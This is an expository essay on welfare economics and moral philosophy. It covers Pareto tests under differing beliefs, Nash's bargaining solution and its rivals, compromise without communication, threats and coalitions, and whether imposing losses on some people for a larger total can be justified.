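No pure bet can pass. In a pure bet, people start with guaranteed amounts of money, and the payments between them add up to zero or less. Under any shared belief, their expected gains in money also add up to zero or less, so at least one person expects no gain. Unless that person enjoys risk, they have no reason to exchange a guaranteed amount for an uncertain one whose average is the same or lower.

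A deal to share a risk can still pass, even if the parties disagree about the odds. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. She thinks the chance of success is 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, thinks it is only 30%. He provides the $1 million in return for half the profit, so he gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. The deal is worthwhile for him if the chance of success is above about 18%, and for Agnes if it is above zero. It passes because both would still want it if they both thought the chance was 50%.

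Gilboa and colleagues concede that their test is pointless under two views of probability. If probabilities are objective quantities that all rational people would agree on, genuine disagreements never arise. If probabilities only describe how someone chooses, a difference in belief is no more a mistake than a difference in taste. Neither view fits how people treat forecasts. Investors with the same data still disagree about inflation, and they ask experts what to believe about it, which they wouldn't do for a matter of taste such as whether they like bananas.

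A more troubling objection is that some changes pass when they shouldn't. In an example that Gilboa and colleagues discuss, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income, which they can put into a joint project. Abigail could end up with 3 and Bart with 0, Bart could end up with 3 and Abigail with 0, or both could end up with 4. Abigail is certain that she will get 3, and Bart is certain that he will, so both want to invest. The project passes because both would still want to invest if they thought all three outcomes equally likely.

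Yet neither believes the third situation can happen. If either is right, their combined income falls from 4 to 3 and one of them is left with nothing. A test based on work by the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong allows only beliefs that lie between those the parties hold, and it would reject the deal. Under such beliefs, the deal benefits Abigail on average only if the first situation has a probability above two thirds, and Bart only if that probability is below one third, so no such belief favours both. Gilboa and colleagues defend their wider range of beliefs by arguing that once we know somebody is wrong, everybody may be. That is a fair point about forecasts in general, but an odd reason to approve a deal that both parties accept because they rule out the only situation in which both would gain.

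*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) examines a stricter alternative, under which every party must gain according to every party's beliefs. Agnes and Barry's deal passes this test too, but a project by another entrepreneur, Ada, fails it. She has no money to invest and would instead work 16 hours a day for three years in return for half the profit. She thinks the chance of success is 90%. Her investor thinks it is 30%, which is high enough for him to invest but, in his view, too low to justify her sacrifice.

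This alternative would exclude Abigail and Bart's project, but it seems too strict for Ada's deal. Ada knows her own business, and the deal could make both her and the investor better off. The investor therefore has reason to voice his doubts, but they don't justify denying that the deal is an improvement. The weaker test allows the deal because both would want it if they shared Ada's belief.

Gilboa and colleagues object to a standard argument for creating new financial markets, that more opportunities to trade bring an economy closer to Pareto efficiency. If a new asset only gives people another way to bet against each other, their eagerness to trade it does not show that the market makes them all better off. Gilboa and colleagues take no position on whether governments should restrict trades that fail their test.

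## Agreements that each party must accept

A government can impose a policy on people who lose from it, but nobody has to sign a contract that makes them worse off. When a change needs everyone's consent, each party compares it with what would happen if they refused, and a large total utility is no reason for a party to accept a loss. In this section, utility represents preferences between lotteries, and any sum of utilities that have not been rescaled assumes that they are on a common scale.

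### A prisoner's dilemma

Ann and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Ann's utility first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 10) |
| Ann defects | (10, 0) | (1, 1) |

Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben does. If he cooperates, she gets 10 instead of 3, and if he defects, she gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true of Ben, so if each looks only at their own payoff, both defect and get 1, though both would have preferred (3, 3). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts each of two prisoners to confess.

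Mutual cooperation is the only outcome in the table that both people prefer to mutual defection, but its total is 6. The largest total is 10, when one person defects and the other cooperates. The cooperator then gets 0, which is less than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

If Ann and Ben play repeatedly, they can take turns defecting. Each then gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5, which is better for both than cooperating every time. In a single game, they could toss a coin to decide who defects, and each would expect 5. Even without a shared coin, they can do better than mutual cooperation if each independently cooperates with a probability of 2/3, which gives each an expected payoff of about 3.67.

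Not every prisoner's dilemma has this feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls a dilemma "pure" if mutual cooperation is efficient even when the players can randomise independently. When both players face the same payoffs, a dilemma is pure only if mutual cooperation gives each player at least the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. The dilemma here is not pure, because that average is 5 and mutual cooperation gives each player only 3.

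Taking turns lets both people benefit from the largest total, but only if they keep to the agreement. Suppose they play twice and Ann defects first. In the second game it is her turn to cooperate and get 0, but she could defect and get 1. Ben would then get 1 from the two games, instead of the 2 he would have got if both had defected each time. Theories of bargaining therefore often assume that agreements are binding.

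### Nash's solution

The *disagreement point* is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. An agreement is *individually rational* if no party is worse off under it than at the disagreement point. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash studied two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and asked which way they should choose.

Suppose Ann and Ben each get a utility of 0 without an agreement. They can agree on X, which gives each of them 2, or Y, which gives Ann −1 and Ben 7. Y has the larger total, 6 instead of 4, but Ann would refuse it because she would lose 1.

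Nash's solution is the individually rational outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. Without lotteries, this is X, where the product is 4. With lotteries, Ann and Ben can agree on Y with probability *q* and X otherwise. Ann then expects to gain 2 − 3*q* and Ben 2 + 5*q*. The product of these expected gains is largest when *q* is 2/15, where Ann expects 1.6, Ben expects about 2.67, and the product is about 4.27. Ann accepts a small chance of losing 1 because she still expects to gain overall.

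The earlier rule of maximising the sum without letting anyone lose would raise *q* to 2/3 and give (0, 5.33), so Ben would take the whole gain and Ann would have no reason to sign. The product rule avoids this because the product is zero whenever either party gains nothing.

Nash did not start from the product. He derived it from four requirements:

- Efficiency: the rule selects a Pareto-efficient agreement.
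- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale independence: a change in the unit or zero point of one party's utility does not affect which agreement the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that the rule did not select disappear, it still selects the same agreement.

The example shows why these requirements lead to the product. If we measure Ann's utility in units of 1.6 and Ben's in units of 2.67, the outcome (1.6, 2.67) becomes (1, 1), X becomes (1.25, 0.75) and Y becomes about (−0.63, 2.63). The two utilities now add up to 2 at X, at Y and at every lottery between them, and no feasible outcome has a higher total. We can then add options until Ann and Ben have exactly the same possibilities, still with no total above 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the rule must select (1, 1). Removing the extra options does not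 change that, and neither does returning to the original units, so the rule must select (1.6, 2.67) in the original problem.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that individual rationality can replace efficiency in this list without changing the solution. Suppose a rule always benefits both parties but selects (0.8, 1.33), only halfway to the frontier. If every option became half as good, scale independence would require the rule to select (0.4, 0.67). But (0.8, 1.33) would still be feasible and no new options would have been added, so the last requirement would force the rule to keep selecting (0.8, 1.33), which contradicts scale independence. Given the other requirements, then, a rule that always benefits both parties must also select an efficient agreement.

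Models of haggling also lead to the product. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash proposed deriving a solution from a model of negotiation as well as from axioms. In the most common model today, as Treutlein describes it, the parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a risk that the talks collapse. With a 10% risk, Ann would offer (1.68, 2.53) and Ben would offer (1.52, 2.81). Each offer gives the other party just enough to accept, since 2.53 is 90% of 2.81 and 1.52 is 90% of 1.68. As the risk shrinks to zero, both offers approach (1.6, 2.67).

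Other solutions also benefit both parties. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most they could gain. Ann could gain at most 2 and Ben at most 5.33 from any deal the other would accept, and each can have about 62% of their maximum, or (1.23, 3.28). So requiring everyone to gain rules out Y but doesn't determine which other deal Ann and Ben should choose.

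### Rescaling utilities before adding them

Some people prefer to keep maximising the sum, but rescale each person's utilities before adding them. One method divides each person's utilities by their range, which is the difference between the utilities of that person's best and worst options. Another divides them by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. Treutlein cites work by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord showing that, under strong assumptions about what we don't know, equal variances make everyone equally likely to change which option is chosen.

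Ann loses 3 and Ben gains 5 in moving from X to Y, so the choice between X and Y depends on how large these two amounts are after rescaling. The variance in the table is taken over all the options, including the disagreement point, with equal probability on each. The last two rows add a fourth option, (−10, 0), which is terrible for Ann and no better for Ben than no agreement.

| Method | Ann's loss from moving to Y | Ben's gain from moving to Y | Choice |
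|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 3 | 5 | Y |
| Equal ranges | 1.00 | 0.71 | X |
| Equal variances | 2.41 | 1.70 | X |
| Equal ranges, with (−10, 0) added | 0.25 | 0.71 | Y |
| Equal variances, with (−10, 0) added | 0.65 | 1.75 | Y |

Both methods at first choose X, which benefits both people. Adding the option (−10, 0), which nobody would ever choose, makes both methods switch to Y. The new option stretches Ann's scale, so her loss of 3 looks small next to the loss of 10 she could have suffered. Nash's solution stays at (1.6, 2.67) because the new option doesn't affect the part of the frontier where both people gain.

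Caspar Oesterheld makes a related objection to equal ranges in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). If a millionaire and a beggar agree to give equal weight to their rescaled preferences, the millionaire spends half their fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. The problem remains if both have equal resources. Suppose one person cares mostly about a goal that can rarely be achieved, while the other is satisfied or dissatisfied by everyday choices. When each person's preferences are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, most everyday choices hardly matter to the first person, so the compromise nearly always favours the second.

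Rescaling can still make sense for a vote that binds everyone, since a party can lose a vote even when the rules are fair. But a party who is free to refuse an agreement needs assurance that it will do at least as well as it would without one, and neither method takes this disagreement point into account.

### Compromise without communication

Oesterheld and Treutlein both study parties who cannot bargain. Both start from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between adding $5 to their own payoff and adding $2 to everybody else's. Each gets $38 if they all help the others, compared with $5 if they all take the $5.

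Taking the $5 is better for each player whatever the others do, so a player who looks only at what their choice causes will take it. Hofstadter thought players should help instead, because people who reason alike will probably reach the same decision. He called this *superrationality*. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Oesterheld accepts it and applies it to civilisations that are too far apart ever to interact but may care about what happens in each other's part of the universe. Treutlein calls this evidential cooperation, because each party's decision to cooperate is evidence that others are cooperating too.

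In Hofstadter's game it is obvious what cooperating means, but when the parties differ, they need a rule for choosing a compromise, and each has to arrive at it alone. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. If one of them spends *x* units on Bob's goals, Bob gains the square root of 2*x*, so the first units help him most. Bob's gains from Alice's spending and from his own are added together.

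| | Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on his own goals | Utilities (Alice, Bob) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0 | 5 | (10, 3.16) | 13.16 |
| Nash's solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | (11.31, 3.84) | 15.15 |
| Largest unweighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | (14, 2) | 16 |

Maximising the sum of utilities would leave Bob with 2 instead of 3.16. Nash's solution benefits both and maximises a weighted sum in which Bob's utility counts about 1.92 times as much as Alice's.

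In both compromises, Alice and Bob spend the same amount on Bob's goals. If Alice spent 3 units on them and Bob spent 1, they could each spend 2 instead, which would help Bob without reducing the 11 units they spend on Alice's goals. This illustrates Treutlein's earlier result that people who act separately need to use the same weights, though the result doesn't determine which weights to use.

### Treutlein's counterexample

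Treutlein's counterexample to equal variances is the earlier game in which the rescaled sum is largest at (−1, 3). Each player has two actions, *a* and *b*.

| | Player 2 takes *a* | Player 2 takes *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes *a* | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) |
| Player 1 takes *b* | (−1, 3) | (−4, 2) |

Action *a* is better for each player whatever the other does, so without a compromise they get (0, 0). Player 1's utilities average −2 and player 2's average 1. The squared distances from these averages add up to 10 for each player, so their variances are already equal and rescaling does not change the ranking.

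Player 1 cannot gain from any compromise in this game. Elsewhere in the same paper, Treutlein assumes that all parties can gain, because those who cannot have no reason to take part. A defender of equal variances can therefore reply that player 1 should never have been included.

Giving player 2 a third action, *c*, answers this reply. Compared with *a*, it raises player 1's payoff by 1.5 and lowers player 2's by 2. If player 1 takes *b* and player 2 takes *c*, they get (0.5, 1), which is better for both than (0, 0). The standard deviations over the six outcomes are now about 1.94 for player 1 and 1.71 for player 2. When each player's payoffs are divided by that player's standard deviation, the sum is about 1.24 at (−1, 3) and 0.84 at (0.5, 1). Equalising variances therefore still selects (−1, 3), which harms player 1, even though (0.5, 1) would benefit both players. Nash's solution selects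 (0.5, 1).

### Oesterheld's case for a common sum

Oesterheld's argument for a weighted sum begins with Harsanyi's theorem. The parties still have to choose the weights, and Oesterheld argues that nobody should favour their own goals. Suppose Alice and Bob can each take 10 units of utility for themselves or give the other 11. If each counts their own utility 20% more than the other's, both keep the 10. With equal weights, both give and receive 11.

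Maximising a shared sum is also practical for parties who cannot communicate. When the total is the sum of their separate contributions, each can maximise it in their own surroundings without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

Oesterheld calls work on equal variances a promising line of research, but does not claim that they are the right choice. Oesterheld proposes requiring the compromise to give everyone the same expected gain. This requirement conflicts with any weights that leave player 1 at −1, so the two authors agree on more than the counterexample suggests, and their disagreement is more about when to measure the gain.

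Oesterheld illustrates this with a remote-controlled cake machine. Tomorrow it will make either strawberry or vanilla cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each agent will be able to press one button to send either one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. Suppose that each flavour is equally likely and that a cake is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to an agent who doesn't.

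| Rule | Agent 1's utility if strawberry | Agent 1's utility if vanilla | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to themselves | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Agent 2's figures are the same with the flavours reversed. The last rule maximises the unweighted sum, and today both agents prefer it. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing and would have done better without a compromise. If the agents instead chose the weights tomorrow, for example by equalising their variances for vanilla cake alone, each would send cake to the other. Both would gain whatever happens, but by less on average. Oesterheld concludes that the agents should settle the weights today and keep to them.

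This is a good reply to the demand that a compromise never leave a party worse off in the end. But as Treutlein points out, even agents who commit in advance have beliefs when they do so, and they will join only if those beliefs lead them to expect a gain. Agent 1 expects to gain, since 2.2 is more than 1.5, but Player 1 in the counterexample knows all the payoffs and expects to lose. The cake machine example therefore supports committing early to a sum that everyone expects to benefit from, but it does not show that equal variances produce such a sum.

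Another of Oesterheld's examples shows that even the right weights may not be enough. Three people own cakes and value each cake separately, so a second cake is worth as much as the first.

| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Owns | Utility now | Could have | Utility then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 3 vanilla | 6 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
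| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 2 |

Although everyone can gain, maximising a weighted sum gives all the cake of each flavour to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, unless there is a tie. Without ties, at least one of the three players gets nothing, because there are only two flavours. Weights of 2, 1 and 4 create the ties that make the division in the table optimal, but giving player 3 all the cake is equally optimal with those weights. The three players would have to agree on the division itself, as Treutlein recommends.

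### Threats

Nash's solution guarantees each party at least its payoff at the disagreement point, but a party may be able to change that point. In the 1953 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash extended his theory to situations in which threats matter. The payoffs below come from an example by Treutlein, with action labels added. Ann's utility is listed first.

| | Ben helps | Ben does not help | Ben does damage |
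|---|---|---|---|
| Ann helps | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Ann does not help | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

Without an agreement or threats, neither party helps and both get 3. If (3, 3) is the disagreement point, Nash's solution is (4, 4), which also has the largest sum.

Now suppose Ben commits to doing damage unless they agree. Carrying out the threat would lower his utility by 1 and Ann's by 6. The disagreement point becomes (−3, 2), and Nash's solution becomes (2.5, 4.75), which they can reach with a lottery between (2, 5) and (4, 4). Ann gets 5.5 more than she would if Ben carried out the threat, so the agreement counts as individually rational. But she gets less than the 3 she would have had without negotiating, and the total has fallen from 8 to 7.25.

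Ben's threat works only if Ann believes he would carry it out even though doing so would leave him worse off. Treutlein doubts that people can always commit to such threats, and thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. The problem may be smaller when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's theory to repeated games with contracts and find that enforcing threats is much less problematic there than in his original model.

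One could measure gains from (3, 3), as if Ben had made no threat. That seems right here, because Ben would do damage only to improve his bargaining position. It is harder to apply when the harmful activity also has an ordinary purpose, as in the case of the Windward Islanders' smog. Someone then has to decide what each party was entitled to before the talks began, and bargaining theory takes those entitlements as given.

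### When a subgroup can do better alone

With three or more parties, some may prefer an agreement that leaves the others out. In one of Treutlein's examples, Ann, Ben and Cara each get 3 without an agreement. Nash's solution would give Ann and Ben about 4.33 each and Cara about 5.67. But Ann and Ben can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, which leaves Cara at 3. They do better without Cara because she can do little for them in return for their help.

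Ann and Ben's separate agreement does not harm Cara in that example. In another of Treutlein's examples, it does:

| | Utilities (Ann, Ben, Cara) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | (5, 5, 15) | 25 |
| All three agree | (6, 6, 17) | 29 |
| Ann and Ben agree without Cara | (8, 8, 5) | 21 |

When Ann and Ben pursue their separate goals, Cara happens to benefit. If they instead pursue a goal that only the two of them share, she loses that benefit. An agreement among all three produces the largest possible total utility and makes everyone better off than they would be with no agreement. Ann and Ben will still reject it, because they can get 8 each by agreeing only with each other.

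No other agreement can keep Ann and Ben from leaving without making Cara worse off. Such an agreement would have to give Ann and Ben at least 8 each and Cara at least 15, a total of 31. The largest feasible total is 29, so even side payments would not be enough.

Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the outcome without any agreement as the disagreement point, and suggests using what each party could secure if the others made whichever efficient agreements were worst for that party. Here that point is (5, 5, 5). Nash's solution from it is (7, 7, 11), which isn't stable because Ann and Ben can still get 8 each by leaving, although Treutlein states that this disagreement point leads to a stable agreement. The outcome (8, 8, 5) is stable, since no group can improve on it for all its members, but it leaves Cara with a third of what she would have had if nobody had cooperated.

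## Is it wrong to make some people worse off for a larger total?

People negotiating a deal can refuse it if it would leave them worse off, but citizens usually cannot refuse a law. It is therefore a moral question whether a government may impose a loss on some people because others gain more. In this section, utility means well-being, and when we use numbers we assume that one person's well-being can be compared with another's.

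### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), Rawls traces the appeal of utilitarianism to the way a sensible person plans a life, accepting a loss now, such as a visit to the dentist, for a larger gain later. On his account, utilitarians treat society this way too, as if an impartial spectator had merged everyone's desires into those of one person. But the person who suffers at the dentist's also gets the healthy teeth, while under B the third person loses 4 and other people get the gains. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

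The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same objection in 1974. He denied that there is any "social entity" that accepts a sacrifice for its own good. He argued that there are only individual people, so a policy that uses one of them to benefit others just uses that person and benefits the others.

The argument has three premises:

1. One person's benefit does not repay another person's loss.
2. Anyone who imposes a loss must be able to justify it to the person who bears it.
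3. A larger total is not such a justification.

If all three are true, it is wrong to move from the start to B merely because the total rises from 15 to 23.

Utilitarians accept that nothing compensates the third person for the loss, but they deny that this makes B wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* adds that Rawls and Nozick too easily assume that a utilitarian must think of society as one big person. A utilitarian can start from the principle that it is rational to keep burdens as low as possible, whoever bears them. The visit to the dentist then applies this principle to a single person. To resist this, Rawls and Nozick have to say that the visit is rational because the later benefit goes to the same person. Neither starting point follows from the mere fact that people are separate.

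Critics also complain that adding up well-being treats people as interchangeable containers for it. *Separateness of Persons*, an online article co-written by the philosopher Richard Chappell, imagines a woman who has enough antivenom for one of two poison victims and is as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that her indifference is a deep mistake, but argues that utilitarianism does not require it. Each victim's well-being is a separate good, so she should feel torn. Similarly, someone who chooses B can regret the third person's loss for that person's sake. This answers the charge of indifference, but the third person still ends up with 1.

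To work out what can be justified to each person, Rawls asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He thinks they would reject the principle of maximising total utility, because nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss just so that others can gain more. Harsanyi argues that an impartial observer would accept the principle.

Utilitarians also reply that a change can be justified to the loser without offering them anything in return. If other people matter to us, we must sometimes accept losses for their sake, and we have no right to veto a change when doing so would be wrong. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom *Separateness of Persons* quotes, point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts this. Rawls's own theory often requires such sacrifices from the wealthy. Refusing B also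 needs a justification, because the first person, who also has only one life, would then miss a gain of 9.

That gain also bears on the claim that a larger total cannot justify a loss. A defender of B can appeal to one person's gain, which is more than twice the third person's loss, instead of to the total. In other cases, no single person's gain is larger than the loss. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an accident traps Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. The interruption would harm no viewer nearly as much as the pain harms Jones, so only the total could justify leaving him there, and most people think it does not. The separateness argument is therefore much more convincing in Jones's case than against B.

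Even where the argument works, it may prove less than Nozick wanted. If other people's gains merely fail to justify the third person's loss, the group lacks one reason to choose B. To rule out B, he needs the stronger claim that imposing the loss wrongs the third person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick makes both claims in one sentence without distinguishing them. He bases the stronger one on respect for people as individuals with their own lives and aims.

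Rawls allows taxes that help the worst off, but Nozick thinks that imposing sacrifices on people for a better distribution fails to respect them just as much as imposing sacrifices for a larger total. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* attributes this political disagreement to their different views of what is morally important about being a person. Nozick's rights protect people against interference, so we cannot tell from the utilities alone whether B violates them. B violates a right if the first person poisons the third person's well, but not if customers simply prefer the first person's shop to the third's, even if the loss is the same.

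Fischer (2024) observes in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons* that existing versions of the objection often target parts of a theory that its supporters can amend. For instance, a utilitarian can answer the complaint about the antivenom without changing any verdict about B.

### A rule that nobody may lose

Never imposing a loss would avoid all these disputes. In 1896 Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this, which was to require unanimous approval for public spending. He called it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for activities that do nothing for them (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009), he argued that under unanimity everyone would receive benefits in line with the tax they paid.

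Suppose a footbridge costs 9 and is worth 7, 4 and 1 to three taxpayers. If each pays 3, the third loses 2 and votes against it. If they pay 5.5, 3 and 0.5, they gain 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and all three vote for it. A rule requiring everyone's vote therefore encourages the group to divide the cost so that nobody loses. Johnson (2010), in *Wicksell's Social Philosophy and his Unanimity Rule*, argues that Wicksell wanted the rule mainly as a practical way to achieve social justice, not just efficiency.

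The economist James Buchanan extended Wicksell's idea to political institutions in general. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of a book he wrote with Gordon Tullock, argues that only the costs of reaching a decision can justify departing from unanimity.

Requiring everyone's consent can make agreement very hard to reach. Each person can hold out for most of the gain. Even if everyone is honest and reasonable, a large group will rarely find a change that harms nobody. If a reform gives each of 1,000 people an independent 1% chance of losing, the chance that nobody loses is about 1 in 23,000.

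*Equity and the Pareto Principle* argues that we often have a duty to do things that make somebody worse off. For example, a university ought to hire the best candidate, even though this may harm the other applicants. The paper also warns that a trade can look harmless only because we have left out people it affects. If one man sells a slave to another, the buyer and seller may both gain while the slave's life becomes much worse.

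A ban on losses also gives no guidance when every option harms someone. If B and C were the only options, the third person would end up worse off than at the start either way, and the ban gives no reason to prefer a loss of 1 to a loss of 4.

The most serious objection is that the ban protects whatever people already have, including what they have no right to. Freeing slaves, for example, harms their owners. Buchanan insisted that reformers start from the existing situation, and Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that his approach commits them to compensating losers even when that situation favours one group. *Exchanges with and without the sword* cites several critics who argue that, on this view, abolishing slavery would have required the slaveowners' consent.

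A government could buy slave owners' consent to abolition, but the payment would treat them as entitled to own slaves. Compensating polluters for polluting less raises the same problem, but it is worse with slavery because a slave's claim to freedom is stronger than any claim to clean air.

Sen's remark that a Pareto-optimal society could be "perfectly disgusting" applies to such cases. In Rawls's example, serfdom is efficient if any reform of it would lower the landowners' prospects. Free labour may be efficient too, if any change to it would lower the labourers' prospects, so we cannot use efficiency to decide which system is just.

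A change that makes everyone better off can still be unjust. Rawls imagines a society that benefits everyone by barring some groups from certain offices, perhaps because the restricted posts attract more talented people. He thinks the excluded groups could still rightly complain, because they would miss the chance to develop and use their abilities in those posts.

### The choice of baseline

Whether B harms the third person depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is (9, 5, 1) instead of (5, 5, 5). The total is still 15, but the first person starts with 4 more and the third with 4 less.

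| Option | Change from (5, 5, 5) | Change from (9, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (6, 6, 6) | +1, +1, +1 | −3, +1, +5 |
| B (14, 8, 1) | +9, +3, −4 | +5, +3, 0 |
| C (12, 6, 4) | +7, +1, −1 | +3, +1, +3 |

From (9, 5, 1), B leaves the third person no better or worse off, so a rule against losses allows it. C benefits everyone. A was the only option that benefited everyone from the original start, but now it harms the first person and breaks the rule. If the group picks the largest total among the options that leave nobody worse off, it chooses A from the original start and B from (9, 5, 1).

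The *status quo* is easy to observe, and people make plans around it. But it also includes the results of past injustice. Suppose the third person has only 1 because the first person stole land that is worth 4 to either of them. With (9, 5, 1) as the baseline, the rule forbids returning the land, because the thief would lose 4. It allows B, which makes the thief even better off and leaves the victim with 1.

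A second possible baseline is *what would happen otherwise*. Suppose all three people have 5 today, but a river is changing course and will soon water the first person's fields instead of the third's. If nobody acts, the result will be (9, 5, 1). The third person will lose 4 with or without B, so it would be odd to blame B for the loss. This is the right baseline for working out what a policy causes, and gains in the climate models were measured against it, under the name "business as usual".

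It works less well when the baseline depends on a threat. If the first person will divert the river unless the group adopts B, using (9, 5, 1) as the baseline rewards the threat, just as the baseline in the bargaining example rewarded Ben's threat of damage. Buchanan's theory has such a baseline. He argued that people continually renegotiate the social contract, and Econlib explains that it must give each person at least what they could expect if negotiations began again from anarchy. Someone who would do well in anarchy because they are strong or ruthless can therefore demand more.

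Rawls instead proposes *a fair starting point*, an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. He calls this "the appropriate initial status quo". He thinks that people behind this veil of ignorance would accept inequalities in income and authority only if the worst off also gain from them, compared with an equal distribution. In (9, 5, 1) the first person's advantage does nothing for the third, so the first person has no complaint if they lose part of it. Rawls explicitly says that the better off may not veto improvements for the worst off.

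For the stolen land, a fair starting point seems clearly the right baseline. But Nozick and Rawls disagree about what a fair start is, and there may be no agreed answer where history is long and disputed. A rule that nobody may lose looks neutral because it avoids weighing people's interests against each other, but choosing its baseline requires a judgement about what each person was entitled to. The rule's moral conclusions depend largely on that judgement.

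### Extra weight for the worse off

The prioritarian view, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, lies between maximising the total and banning all losses. Besides counting everyone's well-being impartially, Broome defines it by two conditions. First, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as it does not reverse their positions. Second, the value of a change does not depend on how well off unaffected people are. For example, the second person has 6 in both A and C, so a prioritarian can choose between A and C by looking only at the other two people.

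Which option is best depends on how much extra weight the worse off should get. Suppose a small gain to a person has a weight of 1 divided by their well-being to the power ε. This is like the British formula for income, but applied to well-being. If ε is 0, everyone's gains have equal weight and B is best. If ε is between about 0.2 and 2, C is best, because the third person's low well-being in B outweighs the larger gains. A and C tie when ε is 2. Above 2, A is best, because the 2 extra units that the third person gets from A count for more than the 6 that the first person gives up.

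With a very large ε, only the worst-off person matters, and we again choose A. Rawls's principle for inequalities is similar, although he meant it for social institutions and groups, not for single decisions about individuals. Taken literally, absolute priority for the worst-off person has absurd results. *Separateness of Persons* points out that we would have to give the most miserable person on Earth a lollipop rather than prevent a nuclear war that would start after that person's death.

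Giving moderate priority to the worse off avoids this, but someone can still lose. With an ε of 1, it selects C, which leaves the third person worse off by 1. The choice also doesn't depend on the baseline, so it would still be C if the baseline were (9, 5, 1). This is an advantage when the baseline is unjust, because a thief cannot use the baseline to justify keeping what they stole.

Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that adding up people's interests, with extra weight for the worse off, is compatible with the separateness of persons. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* disagrees. One of its objections is that prioritarians neglect reasons of prudence. Suppose Ann lives alone and must make the earlier choice between a well-being of 4.9 for certain and an even chance of 10 or 0. If she should be neutral about risk,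 the gamble is better for her. But a prioritarian who averages the square roots of her possible levels would refuse it on her behalf, even though no one else has a claim.

This objection depends on how we measure well-being. If the certain outcome is better for Ann, her caution already explains the refusal. Broome therefore treats the choice of measure as central to whether the priority view is credible.

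No choice of weights can resolve Kanbur's worry about offsetting one poor person's loss with another's gain. If the two are equally poor, giving priority to the poor weights them equally, so a larger gain still outweighs the loss. He noted in 2005 that world poverty was forecast to fall because of progress in India and China, even though poverty in Africa was likely to rise. A single figure for the whole world would hide the Africans' losses, however much weight it gave to the poor.

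### Limits on how much anyone may lose

A group could instead maximise the total but forbid losses above a certain size. If nobody may lose more than 1 compared with where they started, B is ruled out and C has the largest remaining total. If the limit is below 1, the group chooses A, and if it is 4 or more, the group chooses B.

Such a limit fits how most people think about taxes. They accept that a government may take a modest amount from them to help others, but not their home or health. The limit also makes it more likely that gains from other policies will make up for the loss. But it has to apply to the combined loss from many policies, because four policies that each took 1 from the third person would leave that person with 1, as B does.

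A limit on losses still depends on the baseline. If the group starts from (9, 5, 1), a limit of 1 rules out A because the first person would fall from 9 to 6. The group could instead set a minimum level for each person. A minimum of 4 selects C and a minimum of 5 selects A, whatever the baseline.

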